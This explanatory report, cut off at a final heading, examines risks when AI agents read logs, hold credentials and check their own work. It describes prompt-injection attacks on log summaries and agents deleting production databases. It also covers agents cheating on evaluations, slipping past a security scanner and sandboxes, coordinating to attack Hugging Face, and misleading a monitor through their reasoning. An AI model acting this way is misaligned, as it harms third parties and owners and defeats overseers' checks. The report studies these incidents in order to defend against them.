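Pandey and Bhujang's May 2026 study concerns assistants that read security logs for human analysts. The model, GPT-4o mini, had no tools and either labeled each record as malicious or harmless, summarized it, or recommended a response. Each test included 120 records of simulated attacks on a company's systems, and the researchers added text to each of these records to try to make the model overlook the attack.

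Plain commands to ignore its instructions never led the model to label an attack as harmless, but false claims of authority did 68% of the time when the model had no protection. Summaries were more vulnerable, and planted text that imitated the end of the log and then gave a reassuring verdict distorted 96% of them. The distorted summaries usually left the attack out, described it mildly or concluded that no action was necessary. They rarely called it harmless outright, so software that searched for an explicit "harmless" label would have missed nearly all of them.

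Pandey and Bhujang then tried three defenses against this attack on summaries:

- Labeling each field and telling the model that the contents were untrusted reduced the success rate to 75%.
- Adding a filter that removed suspicious phrases brought it down to 27%.
- Using the labels without the filter, but restricting the model's output to fixed templates, left it at 38%.

Templates limit what the model can write, but an injection can still affect which template it chooses. Across all the attacks and tasks, the average attack success rate fell from 26.6% with no defense to 11.8% with templates.

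The study used one small, older model and artificial logs, so newer models may do much better. The researchers scored only the model's text and didn't test whether analysts would have believed it. Still, people use these summaries to avoid reading the logs, so they have little chance of noticing what a summary omits.

Attackers could use log entries to insert phishing links into the explanations that Google Cloud's Gemini assistant gave users. Tenable's *The Trifecta* describes how the security company's researchers planted text in a log through the line that identifies a visitor's browser. When a test user asked Gemini to explain the entry, its summary included the researchers' phishing link, which could have tricked the user into giving up a password. Google has since stopped displaying clickable links in log summaries.

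### Personal data and secrets in telemetry

Logs can contain secrets as well as customers' names, email addresses, locations and purchases, sometimes because a developer recorded a whole request to make debugging easier. In 2018 Twitter advised all its users to consider changing their passwords after a bug wrote unmasked passwords to an internal log.

When an agent searches production logs or metrics, the results enter its prompt. If an outside company runs the model, the data goes to that company, and a copy may remain in the agent's saved session. Even if no attacker is involved, the data's owner has to consider who can read those sessions and how long they are kept.

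A raw production log can give an agent two parts of Willison's lethal trifecta, private data and text that an attacker may have written. The attacker can then steal the data if the agent also has a way to send it out. OECD's *GrafanaGhost AI Vulnerability Enables Silent Data Exfiltration* (2026) describes such a flaw in the AI features of Grafana, a widely used monitoring product. Attackers could have used indirect prompt injection to extract financial and customer information without a password or any action by the user. Researchers found the flaw before any reported theft, and Grafana has fixed it. The case therefore shows that the attack was possible, but not how often anyone used it.

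An agent that reads telemetry but has no command line or internet access avoids most of the attacks in Shah's and Tenet's tests. To investigate the double charges, the shop's owner could also limit the agent to order numbers, charge times and idempotency keys, which would be enough to reveal the 26-hour gap. Full logs are riskier, partly because they can contain working passwords or access tokens. An agent with other tools may be able to use these to enter systems that the owner never meant to open to it.

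## What happens when checking requires passwords and access keys?

An agent can read its own code without logging in anywhere, but it usually needs a key to confirm what the code did. It needs credentials to look up a payment in the payment company's records, to check with the hosting company whether a new release is running, and to query the database, which is the only place that shows whether a change to it worked.

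Railway's *Public API*, the documentation for a cloud host's programming interface, illustrates the difficulty. It separates queries, which only read, from mutations, which change something. The access tokens don't follow that division. A developer can create three types of token in Railway's dashboard:

- An account token covers everything the developer can do, in every project.
- A workspace token covers one team's workspace.
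- A project token covers one environment of one project, such as the test copy or production.

The token types differ in how much of the account they cover, and the documentation lists no read-only type. A developer who wants an agent to confirm that a release succeeded will therefore probably give it a token that can also change or delete the release. Outside apps can request narrower permissions through a separate sign-in process.

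### How access spreads

Many developers knowingly give agents powerful access keys. In *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, a post on the blog of Prisma, which makes database management software, Madden (2026) writes that giving an agent production credentials is considered bad practice but that "lots of us do it anyway", especially on small projects, because it is convenient.

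Agents also pick up keys that nobody meant to give them. Developers often keep a database's address and password in a file called `.env` in the project folder, and programs that run in that folder load it automatically. Wisp's *How to Forensically Investigate a Database Wipe* describes an agent that wiped a production database this way. The agent ran a database command in a folder whose `.env` file contained production credentials, though it had never looked for them. The same command would have done no damage if the file had contained a local database's address. The team's automated release pipeline could run only two safe database commands, but the agent's session was outside that pipeline.

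Markovic (2026) reports in *AI agents inherit employee access, and nobody's watching how they use it* that agents built inside customer databases and project trackers often run on employees' credentials and outside the usual security controls. Such an agent may be able to open whatever the employee can, even when its task doesn't require it.

Connecting an agent to more tools leaves more keys in files. GitGuardian, a company that sells secret-detection software, found 24,008 different secrets in public configuration files for MCP tools on GitHub, the code-hosting site, and confirmed that 2,117 were valid. GitGuardian partly blames setup guides that tell developers to paste keys into those files. In *The New .env*, Radware, another security vendor, examined the files of standing instructions that developers write for agents and found that some contained Stripe keys or passwords to production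 databases. In two-thirds of the projects that leaked a key this way, the key appeared nowhere else in the documentation, so the developers had apparently written it down for the agent.

### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a program that misuses its permissions because someone who lacks them led it to. The programmer Norm Hardy described the standard example in 1988. A compiler, which turns source code into a program that a computer can run, had permission to write in a protected folder because it kept usage statistics there. The same folder held the company's billing records. Users could choose where the compiler saved its debugging output, and one of them named the billing file. The user didn't have permission to change that file, but the compiler did, and it overwrote the billing records.

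An agent is easier to confuse than a compiler because any text it reads may redirect it. The customer who plants a refund instruction in a delivery note exploits this. Checking the agent's identity would not stop the refund, because the request comes with a valid key from the program the owner authorized, and the payment company cannot tell that a customer suggested it.

Much the same can happen by accident. If an agent wrongly believes that a key controls only a test system, the service will still carry out the agent's request because the key is valid.

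In an early and well-known case in July 2025, Replit's agent, which builds and runs apps for users, deleted a production database during a code freeze. Jason Lemkin, an investor who was trying the product, had declared the freeze, meaning that the agent was to change nothing without permission. When he asked why it had deleted the database, the agent wrote that it had seen database queries return nothing and had "panicked". It also told him that the data could not be restored, but he then restored it. A clearer view of the system might have helped the agent interpret the empty results, but the agent already knew it needed permission to make changes. The deletion was possible because an agent doing development work could write to the production database, and Replit responded by separating development from production.

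### The PocketOS deletion, April 2026

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for reservations, payments and vehicle records. On April 24, 2026, according to the AI Incident Database, a Cursor agent running Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the company's production database. PocketOS's founder, Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, gives this sequence:

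1. The agent was doing a routine task in staging, a test environment, when a credential failed to match.
2. It decided to fix the problem by deleting a volume, the unit of storage in which Railway keeps a database's files.
3. It went looking for a token and found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains.
4. It sent Railway a single request to delete a volume, which turned out to hold the production data. The deletion took nine seconds.

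The volume's backups disappeared with it, and the newest copy Crane could restore was three months old. The next day, a Saturday, customers arrived at rental counters where staff had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping reconstruct reservations from Stripe payments, calendars and confirmation emails.

The agent almost certainly used a Railway token. Crane and Railway disagree about a good deal, but both say this, and both published the command that the agent sent to Railway. Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026) adds that the token was long-lived and covered the whole account. Smith (2026), in *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds*, says instead that the agent used a key to Amazon's cloud service, AWS.

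Crane and Abdelwahab disagree about whether PocketOS could have used a weaker token. Crane wrote that Railway's tokens could not be limited by operation, environment or resource, so each was "effectively root", the term for unlimited control of a system. Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, replied for Railway that narrower tokens existed, though the company's token page "didn't make it obvious which one to pick". Railway's documentation supports Abdelwahab on environments, since a project token works in only one, but it also supports Crane's claim that tokens could not be limited by operation.

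The second point may matter more here. PocketOS needed the token to manage web domains, presumably those of its live service. A project token for production would have kept the agent out of other projects, but if the token allowed any operation within production, the agent could still have deleted the production volume. A token limited to the staging environment or to editing domains would not have allowed the deletion, but Railway's documentation lists no domain-only token.

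When Crane asked the agent afterward what it had known, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. It said it had not checked whether the two environments shared the volume or read Railway's documentation. A model's explanation of an earlier action is weak evidence of what caused the action, because the model composes it later from the record of the session. Still, the agent's account is consistent with what happened.

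The agent probably didn't need more access to avoid the mistake. Its token covered the whole account, so it could have looked up which environment the volume belonged to before sending the deletion. Crane says that both Cursor's rules and the project's own told the agent not to take destructive steps unless the user requested them, but these instructions didn't prevent the deletion.

Railway's dashboard gave people 48 hours to undo a deletion, but deletions through its programming interface took effect immediately. The company has since extended the 48-hour window to those deletions. It also recovered the database, and Abdelwahab reports that PocketOS has all its data back.

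### A production database used as scratch space, July 2026

On July 28, 2026, an agent working on a hobbyist's website emptied the site's database while running `prisma migrate diff`, a command that compares two versions of a database's structure. Someone reading the command's name could easily take it for a harmless check.

The danger was in the setting that gives the address of Prisma's shadow database. Older versions of Prisma replayed every past change in this second, disposable database to work out what the real one should look like. Madden explains that Prisma empties the shadow database at the start of every run, without a prompt, because it is supposed to contain nothing of value. Prisma usually creates the shadow database itself, but some hosting companies don't allow that, so the user has to supply an address, and Prisma erases whatever is there.

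The agent supplied the address of the live database. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian report whose title quotes the agent's admission of fault, explains how the agent got the address. The developer was reworking some of the site's pages and had connected Claude Opus 5 directly to the database, which Supabase hosted. The agent had permission to run commands and fix problems with the data and its structure on its own.

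Prisma reset all 22 tables, erasing the site's users, their reviews and almost 130 entries about software tools. Prisma then began to rebuild the structure from an outdated list of changes that lacked two of the tables, so those two disappeared entirely. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026) records that the developer later recovered or rebuilt most of the content.

Two misunderstandings could have led to this, and it is unclear from the published accounts which one did. If the agent thought the live database was a test copy, a quick query would have shown real users and reviews, and it already had the access to run one. If it knew the database was live but not that Prisma would erase it, more data from the database would not have helped, because it needed to know what Prisma would do. Prisma's documentation warned against using the same address for both databases.

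The agent noticed the damage within minutes, stopped, and told the developer what it had done. Being able to see the database helped it report the accident honestly, but the data was already gone.

The important permission was the right to delete tables. The command would have failed with a read-only database account. But the developer wanted the agent to repair the database's structure, which it couldn't do with read-only access. The agent could have done the work on a copy of the database.

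Madden calls such cases "tool failures" and argues that database software has long left users to protect themselves. Prisma 8, which he is promoting, has no shadow database and no reset command. He also describes an earlier accident that is a counterexample to the idea that feedback makes agents safer. Database tools often refuse to run a destructive command and then print the option that overrides the refusal, such as "Use the --accept-data-loss flag to ignore the data loss warnings". An agent that reads the message and wants the command to succeed may simply add the option. Madden says this is how an agent asked to change one field dropped 87 tables. The project's `.env` file pointed at production, and the tool did not check for that.

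Accidents of this kind have been reported with more than one company's models. In *Critical Bug Report*, a post on a Google forum, a user describes asking Google's Antigravity, running Gemini 3.1 Pro, to investigate a problem with an administrator's login. The user then found the whole database empty. According to the agent's explanation, it had deleted everything while trying to reset the password.

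### When reading is enough to cause harm

An agent can expose a password without changing anything. Configuration files often mix ordinary settings with secrets such as passwords, and an agent that opens one to check a port number also reads any passwords in it. As with production logs, those passwords then go to the company that runs the model.

In November 2026, Udinmwen reported in *A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords* that a coding assistant had repeatedly exposed production passwords and access tokens for human-resources systems, over ten sessions, by reading entire configuration files. Udinmwen also describes a routine code review in which an assistant couldn't find its configuration file and read all of the computer's environment variables instead. These settings, which the operating system passes to programs, included live passwords. Neither leak required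 the assistant to log in with the passwords.

Udinmwen attributes part of the problem to agents' lack of lasting memory. A warning in one session has no effect on the next unless someone saves it where the agent will read it.

An experiment by Roleke suggests that this behavior is common. Roleke put realistic but fake secrets into six software projects, had coding agents work on them, and recorded every message the agents sent to OpenAI or Anthropic. When one prompt asked the agents to look around the code and help set it up, every agent sent at least one secret in every project, on every run. That prompt practically invited them to open configuration files, so the result doesn't show how often they would do so while fixing a bug. The secrets also went only to the model's provider, which is much less serious than publishing them. But the agents had no hostile text to mislead them and made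 no obvious mistake, since they read the files that a person setting up the project would have read.

A harness that saves secrets can expose them to more people. Claude Code asks the user before it runs certain commands. If the user chooses not to be asked again, it stores the approved command in a settings file, along with any password in it. If the user later publishes the project folder, the password may be published too. The Hacker News' *Claude Code's “Don't Ask Again” File Exposes Passwords and Keys* (2026) reports that the security company Apiiro found 2,539 credentials in 1,994 public projects. Some of the credentials were outside the settings file. According to InfoQ's *Claude Code Has Been Leaking Secrets through its "Don't Ask Again" Feature* (2026), Apiiro also found secrets in older versions of files and in saved conversations with agents.

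Attackers can steal credentials without tricking an agent. GitGuardian analyzed 6,943 machines infected by Shai-Hulud 2, malicious code that spread through software packages, and found 33,185 different secrets on them, or nearly five per machine. Most of the machines (59%) were automated build servers rather than personal laptops. An agent with access to files on such a machine could read the same secrets.

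### How common are these accidents?

Nobody has published a reliable rate for these accidents. The AI Incident Database is the most open about its evidence, but it only includes accidents that someone has made public. Its entry on the July deletion relies on the developer's Reddit post and two articles about it, one of which gives the wrong month. The database also groups similar accidents as "variants" under the first one reported, so it has fewer entries than submitted accidents.

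The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that labels news events as AI incidents and adds AI-written summaries. Its entry *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) lists "significant data loss" among the consequences. That was a fair description in the first days, but Railway then restored the data, as Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* reported later the same week. A damage total based on such entries would include a loss that Railway reversed.

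Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* gives the largest tally, 188 cases in which agents caused harm with no attacker involved. Cyera sells products to prevent such harm, so its report is best used to find individual cases rather than for its total. The total also depends on how Cyera found the cases, what it counted as damage, and whether it merged multiple reports of the same event.

Even a complete list of accidents wouldn't show how risky it is to give an agent a production key. Researchers would also need to know how many agents have one and how often they use it. Companies rarely publish those figures, and they have little reason to announce a deletion they managed to undo. Counts of leaked keys are similarly limited because they cover only public projects. Apiiro, GitGuardian and Radware can show that developers leave many secrets where agents and strangers can read them, but not what share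 of developers do so.

### Missing information or excess authority?

The PocketOS and Prisma accidents each required both a wrong belief and a key that let the agent act on it. The agent would probably have stopped if it had known what it was about to delete. A key without permission to delete would have been a more dependable safeguard, because the mistake would then have produced an error message.

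Suppose an agent makes 200 requests a day with a powerful key, and one request in 100,000 destroys something important by mistake. The agent would cause an accident every 500 days on average. If better information prevented nine out of ten of these mistakes, the interval would grow to 5,000 days, but a company with 100 such agents would still have an accident every 50 days. Using a key that can't delete anything would prevent all accidental deletions made with that key, even when the agent is confused.

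The comparison supports removing an agent's authority only when its task doesn't require it. An agent that has to change a database needs write access, but confirming that a payment went through or that a table has a new column requires only read access.

PocketOS created its token to manage domains, and the developer in July gave the agent access so it could make repairs. Neither handed over a key just so the agent could check its work, so it would be wrong to blame these deletions on self-verification. They show what can happen when an agent can reach a powerful key, whatever the key was meant for. They give developers no reason to refuse an agent a key that really can only read the records it needs.

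The two cases also don't suggest that seeing more of the system would have made the agents safe. In both, the agent had enough access to investigate further, but it needed to recognize that it was unsure or to know how the tool behaved. When the harm is the exposure of passwords, a wider view causes it, and the agents in Roleke's experiment would have leaked less with a narrower one.

For the owner of the online shop, this makes the contents of the project folder as important as the key they give the agent. A restricted Stripe key offers little protection if the shop's unrestricted key is in a `.env` file in the same folder, because the agent can open the file and use that key instead.

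## Does seeing more lead agents to act beyond their task?

The agent that deleted PocketOS's database used a key it had found to get past an obstacle. No attacker had tricked it. Wider access gives an agent more ways to finish a task, including some that its owner would have forbidden.

Richer observation tools have three drawbacks. People look at the agent's work less often, so a mistake can continue longer. The agent may find an answer key or the code that grades it, and use that instead of doing the work. It may also reach systems unrelated to its task. Most of the detailed evidence comes from 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic investigated their own models for breaking into outside systems during tests.

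### Longer runs with nobody watching

People give agents ways to check their own work partly so that a person doesn't have to, which is why OpenAI's engineers could sleep through Codex's six-hour coding runs. But nobody would notice an agent going wrong while it works unsupervised.

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models attacked real companies' systems during security tests. Each run involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work, during which no person wrote to the model. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes models that can act over days or even weeks. These are tests and research projects, so they don't show how long agents usually run for customers or how often customers interrupt them.

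The incidents do show how long a problem can go unnoticed. One of the four took place in January 2026, but Anthropic didn't find it until August. A July review of about 141,000 test runs had missed it. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged. The two affected organizations that Anthropic had reached by late July hadn't noticed the intrusions either, according to its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

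A long run also gives an agent time to get around obstacles. OpenAI asked one of its models to improve the training of a small language model, a task taken from a public contest, and told it to post the results only to the company's Slack. The contest's instructions were to post on GitHub, and the model followed those instead. A sandbox blocked its access to GitHub. Earlier models had given up at that point, but this one spent an hour looking for a flaw in the sandbox, found one, and posted the results on GitHub. The contest's instructions had the same effect as a prompt injection, although nobody had planted them to mislead an agent.

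OpenAI paused internal use of the model after incidents like this one. It found that its models retained instructions less well during long runs, and trained the new model to retain them better. It also added a monitor that reviews the whole run, since steps that each look acceptable can together produce a result the user would not approve of. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user. OpenAI reported no serious circumvention in the first several weeks after restoring access.

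### Finding the answer instead of working it out

An agent with web search can look up the solution to a problem as well as methods for solving it. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) measured how often models look up the solution in cybersecurity exercises where they have to break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. It ran 22 models through 23 exercises under three sets of instructions and audited all 1,518 runs.

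Under the ordinary instructions, the models passed 41.5% of the exercises but solved only 26.1% without cheating. So 37.1% of the passes involved cheating, and all but one model cheated. Some searched the internet for published answers, while others read the hidden text from files in the test's infrastructure.

Kouremetis then told the models to solve the exercises legitimately and not to search for the answers. The strictest version listed forbidden behaviors and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. The cheating rate fell from 33.0% to 8.5%, but eight models still passed some exercises by cheating, and the cheating shifted from web search toward the test's infrastructure. Four models cheated more under some of the stricter instructions, but that could easily be chance, since each model had only 23 runs under each set of instructions.

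These rates probably overstate the problem for ordinary work, because the exercises reward a model for probing its surroundings. Estimates also depend heavily on the audit. Kouremetis cites an earlier audit by NIST, the US standards agency, that found cheating in just 0.3% of logs from Cybench, a benchmark of such exercises.

OpenAI's long-running model also went looking for answers while working on a problem. It noticed that other systems had submitted successful private solutions, and tried to recover them from the evaluation server. When a security scanner blocked the attempt, the model disguised what it was doing to get past the scanner. It did not hide this from the user, and explained the purpose in both its messages and its reasoning.

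Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, measures cheating on more ordinary tasks. It reports the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The scenarios span 11 environments, and cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store of software builds deleted a large file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it.

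| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Gray Swan compared models, not levels of access, so the tracker can't show whether an agent cheats more when it can see more. On the same set of scenarios, the highest cheating rate is nearly 80 times the lowest. Access gives an agent the opportunity to cheat, but how often it does so depends greatly on the model.

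Cheating is a particular problem for self-verification because it makes the check unreliable. An agent that can read the grading code may change its work to pass the checks without fixing the fault. Its report that all checks passed would then be accurate, but it would be little evidence that the work is correct.

### From fooling a grader to attacking a company

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of an isolated test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The agents were taking a test of hacking ability with reduced safeguards. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* notes that nobody had instructed them to target Hugging Face.

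Outlook Business' *OpenAI has strengthened isolation and network controls after the Hugging Face incident* repeats OpenAI's early explanation that the agents were trying to get the test answers. Investigators from METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, and a colleague from Redwood Research later spent six days at OpenAI examining the records. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so they could fool it or tamper with it.

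About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Some risked failing their own task to run experiments whose results would help the others. The agents also studied how to falsify the records of their work, because they wrongly believed the scorer would check whether they had solved the task as intended.

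In this case, the agents left their test environment and attacked Hugging Face to observe how the grader worked. They treated the company's security as an obstacle to that.

### Four models that thought they were offline

The incidents at Anthropic had a different cause. A configuration mistake had left the models' test environments connected to the internet, so the models didn't have to break out. An outside company had built the tests, which were capture-the-flag exercises like those in Kouremetis's study. Anthropic told each model it had no internet access but didn't specify which systems it could attack. The models ran without the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic adds to its released products.

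- **Claude Mythos 5** published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used a credential from one of them to enter a security company's database.
- **An internal research model** lost contact with its target when the test environment shut the target down. It went looking for a replacement and broke into an unrelated company's system.
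- **Claude Opus 4.7** failed to solve its exercise, then found a real company with almost the same name as the fictional one and attacked that. This happened in four separate runs.
- **An early version of Claude Opus 4.6** accidentally cut off its own target and tried to abandon the task. The command for giving up didn't work. It tried seven more times during the run, and in between it broke into a third party's machine.

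In July, Anthropic first described the incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure" than a failure of the models, reasoning that the models had attacked real systems because they believed the systems were part of a simulation. It withdrew that explanation in September after longer study. Anthropic still held that isolation would have prevented the incidents, but concluded that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing and had been reckless about possible harm. METR is conducting an independent investigation.

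### How Mythos 5 read the evidence

Mythos 5 had plenty of evidence that it was on the real internet. It dealt with real websites and a real payment processor, and security scanners installed its package. Early on, it wrote that uploading the package to the real registry would be a real attack and "not okay". Then it became fairly confident that the internet was simulated, and carried on.

To test whether the model could recognize this evidence, Anthropic showed the output of each tool call from the run to a fresh instance of Mythos 5, without the preceding context. The fresh instances judged 79% of the outputs to be signs of a real system. During the run, the model had clearly labeled incoming evidence as real only three times, or after about 1% of its actions. It described the evidence as part of the simulation after 72% of its actions and did not address whether it was real after the remaining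 27%.

The comparison exaggerates the bias somewhat. Anthropic asked the fresh instances directly whether each output was real, while the original model was working on a task and nobody asked it. Anthropic had also falsely told the original model that there was no internet access. A model that believed this had a reason to treat a realistic website as a good imitation. But that reason got weaker with each further sign that the system was real, and Mythos 5 never systematically tested whether it was.

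Its answers also changed in a direction that the evidence doesn't explain. Anthropic paused copies of the run at many points and asked whether the model's actions might affect real systems. Shortly after Mythos 5 committed to the upload, it acknowledged the possibility in about 88% of its answers. That share fell to around 15% within 200 actions and was near zero by the time the model published the package. It rose to about 40% after the harness condensed the conversation for the second time to save space, which suggests that the accumulated record of the model's own work had helped sustain its belief that its actions wouldn't affect real systems.

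Mythos 5 also admitted possible harm more often when the researchers described the question as a private note that its operators wouldn't read (27%, up from 13%). Anthropic found no evidence that the model was knowingly dishonest in its reasoning, although tools for examining its internal state gave weak hints of doubts that it didn't express.

The model's reasoning could mislead other software too. Anthropic tested a monitor that reads transcripts after the fact to catch sabotage and extreme recklessness. The monitor flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat everything as simulated. When the researchers removed the reasoning and left only the messages, tool calls and results, the monitor flagged about half.

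### What made the models stop

Anthropic also reran the models from points in the original transcripts, changing what the models saw. Most of the changes were either signs that the target was real or unambiguous statements about the target or what the model was allowed to do.

| Model | What the researchers added | Reruns in which the model went ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Nothing | About 45% |
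| Mythos 5 | Technical details typical of a real system | About 45% |
| Mythos 5 | A line stating that the host was live on the public internet | 0% by the original route |
| Research model | Nothing | 94.5% |
| Research model | A statement in its own reasoning that the company was real | 0% |
| Opus 4.7 | Nothing | 69% |
| Opus 4.7 | A registration record for a business several years old | 67% |
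| Opus 4.7 | A banner from the target stating that access was not permitted | 23%, nearly all of it only reading |
| Opus 4.7 | A note from the operator prohibiting access | 0% |

The technical details raised the share of reruns in which Mythos 5 wrote that the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but it attacked just as often. In one rerun it wrote that the registry looked real or was a very complete simulation, and that it was "proceeding regardless". The explicit line stopped it from uploading the package as planned, but in 22% of the reruns with that line it started looking for a simulated way to do the same thing.

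The research model had shown more concern in the original run. After losing its target, it tested whether the internet was real and decided that it was inside a complete replica. Fresh instances judged 66% of the same evidence to be signs of a real system, while the model had judged 31% that way during the run. Much later in the run, the model recognized the name of a real company, declared it out of scope and stopped.

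In July, Anthropic had presented this as an encouraging sign about its newest model, but reruns made it look more like luck. When rerun from the moment of recognition, the model stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. If it had the same independent chance of stopping in every ten actions, it would need about 120 actions to reach an even chance of having stopped. Anthropic notes that the chances may not be independent, in which case the model might have continued indefinitely. Recognition did matter, because the model never stopped when the researchers replaced the company's name with a fictitious one.

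Opus 4.7 already had enough evidence that its target was real. When asked, it agreed 89% of the time that the company was real, but 75% of the time it also claimed to be authorized, apparently because it mistook being able to reach the company from the test network for permission. When the researchers asked who exactly had granted the authorization, it admitted every time that nobody had.

Anthropic also revised the research model's instructions to let it end the task without penalty if a fault in the environment had made the task impossible. It then gave up in every rerun within four turns of finding that its target was gone. At the later point, when it had been debating whether the internet was real, it gave up within ten turns in 40% of reruns. The early version of Opus 4.6 had tried to give up from the start, but a broken command prevented it.

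All of these reruns begin partway through a transcript, so some of the bad behavior may be the model continuing what it had already been doing. Anthropic tested this by reminding Mythos 5 that it could interact only with systems named in its task. The model stopped 90% of the time when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but only 40% of the time when three turns of its own work came after the reminder.

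### Do newer models behave better?

Anthropic simulated the incidents to test newer models from the start of a run. In one group of simulations, models could solve a capture-the-flag exercise only by going outside the permitted systems. The researchers counted runs in which the model took at least one severely harmful action, such as planting a malicious package or breaking into a third party's system. In another group, models had ordinary software jobs that they couldn't finish without crossing the sandbox's boundary.

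| Model | Severely harmful action in the exercise | Tried to leave the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did much better than Mythos 5, but they still took harmful actions in nearly a third of runs, which is a high rate. They also did worse than Opus 4.6, an older model, so the results don't show steady improvement.

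The rates are probably higher than an ordinary test would find, because the software running the simulation was meant to provoke bad behavior. They are also hard to interpret because the newer models took severely harmful actions only after writing, correctly, that the environment was simulated. A model that behaves recklessly only in simulations would do no damage, but Mythos 5 had shown that a model can be wrong about whether its environment is simulated, and Anthropic can't safely test the same behavior on real companies.

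Training seems to explain some of the difference. While developing Mythos 5, Anthropic left out a few training tasks that rewarded the model for accepting that a job was impossible, partly because of weak evidence that these tasks made it lazy. Anthropic now considers leaving them out a mistake. In a later experiment, a version of the model trained on a wider set of such tasks showed less biased reasoning, with a median score of 2 on a ten-point scale where 1 is best, compared with 4 for Mythos 5.

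Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also names flawed training tasks, which a model can complete only by cheating, as a cause. When Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 environments vulnerable to cheating, the model became willing to attack simulated outside systems to succeed at its task. If this explanation is right, flawed training tasks may lead models both to find answer keys and to enter other people's systems.

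### Can better evidence stop an agent?

These incidents give some support for letting agents observe more. The research model stopped because it saw a company's name. Mythos 5 didn't carry out its original plan because of an explicit statement that the host was real, and a banner on the target's system cut Opus 4.7's activity by two-thirds. An agent that couldn't see its surroundings would have missed all of these warnings.

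But the ordinary evidence in the runs, the kind a browser or a log provides, had little effect on what the models did. Web pages don't usually include a notice that they are real and that visitors have no permission to change them. The interventions that worked every time gave the models the conclusion as well as the evidence. For the research model, Anthropic wrote the conclusion directly into its reasoning, which no observation tool can do.

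The incidents therefore support the more pessimistic reading, at least for an agent that has worked toward a goal for hours and has no acceptable way to give up. When such an agent sees more evidence, it has more to explain away. Mythos 5 even believed that the security scanners that installed its package were scripted actors in the exercise. In ordinary coding tasks, by contrast, agents miss errors because they overlook a fault or lack the right standard for judging it. Fresh instances of Mythos 5 could judge most of the evidence correctly.

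Anthropic observed this under extreme conditions, having told the models to hack something, switched off the usual safeguards, and misinformed them about their internet access. It considers the behavior unlikely in ordinary use. But the misinformation can't fully explain the behavior, because the UK AI Security Institute reported unauthorized actions by Mythos 5 in a test that deliberately gave the model internet access.

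A milder version could happen at the online shop. Suppose the owner tells the agent that the test copy cannot charge anyone, but has left a live payment key in it. If the agent runs a payment and sees a genuine-looking receipt, it might conclude that the test system is very realistic and run twenty more. Anthropic now advises its testing partners to phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims about the environment. The instruction "Do not charge any card" would still apply if the owner were wrong about the key, although the agent might forget it during a long run.

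### OpenAI's decision to train offline

On September 20, 2026, another OpenAI model got online during a training run, this time through a badly configured server. OpenAI paused its most advanced training for 11 days. In October it removed live internet access from all such training, as announced in OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*. The models now search and browse a stored copy of the web.

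According to *OpenAI cuts live internet from all frontier model training* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI based its decision to cut access on the current state of alignment research, monitoring and internet security, and will keep the restriction until it has better safeguards. Anthropic had cut live internet access from its internal evaluations two weeks earlier. OpenAI kept the restriction as part of a wider policy in *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November. If monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, the job stops automatically, and a central system can halt a job's output within 35 seconds of an order.

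OpenAI limited what its models can observe in order to contain them. A model can still learn from a stored page, but it can't see what has changed since the page was saved or how a live site responds to its actions. An agent would need to see both to check work on a real website. A stored page may also contain published answers to test questions, so the change does more to keep models away from other people's systems than to stop them from cheating.

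Even the containment is incomplete, because the tests still need some outside connections to run and to let people monitor them. OpenAI had teams of its strongest models attack the new environment. Some escaped from the small virtual machines meant to hold them, while others found hidden ways to signal between separate machines. OpenAI fixed the flaws they found and reported no easy way out that its monitors would miss, but it expects future models to find more flaws.

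The restriction applies to models in development, which may not have finished their safety training. OpenAI's customers can still give its released models a live browser. OpenAI, which has the most information about these models, decided that it could not yet rely on their judgment or its own monitoring enough to leave the connection open during training. A developer who connects an agent to production usually has a better-trained model, but seldom has monitoring nearly as extensive.

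## How can an agent see results with as little access as possible?

OpenAI's stored copy of the web gave its models much of the web's information without a live connection. The principle behind this is about fifty years old, and developers can often apply it to agents that check their own work, supplying the evidence without most of the access that usually comes with it.

### Least privilege since 1975

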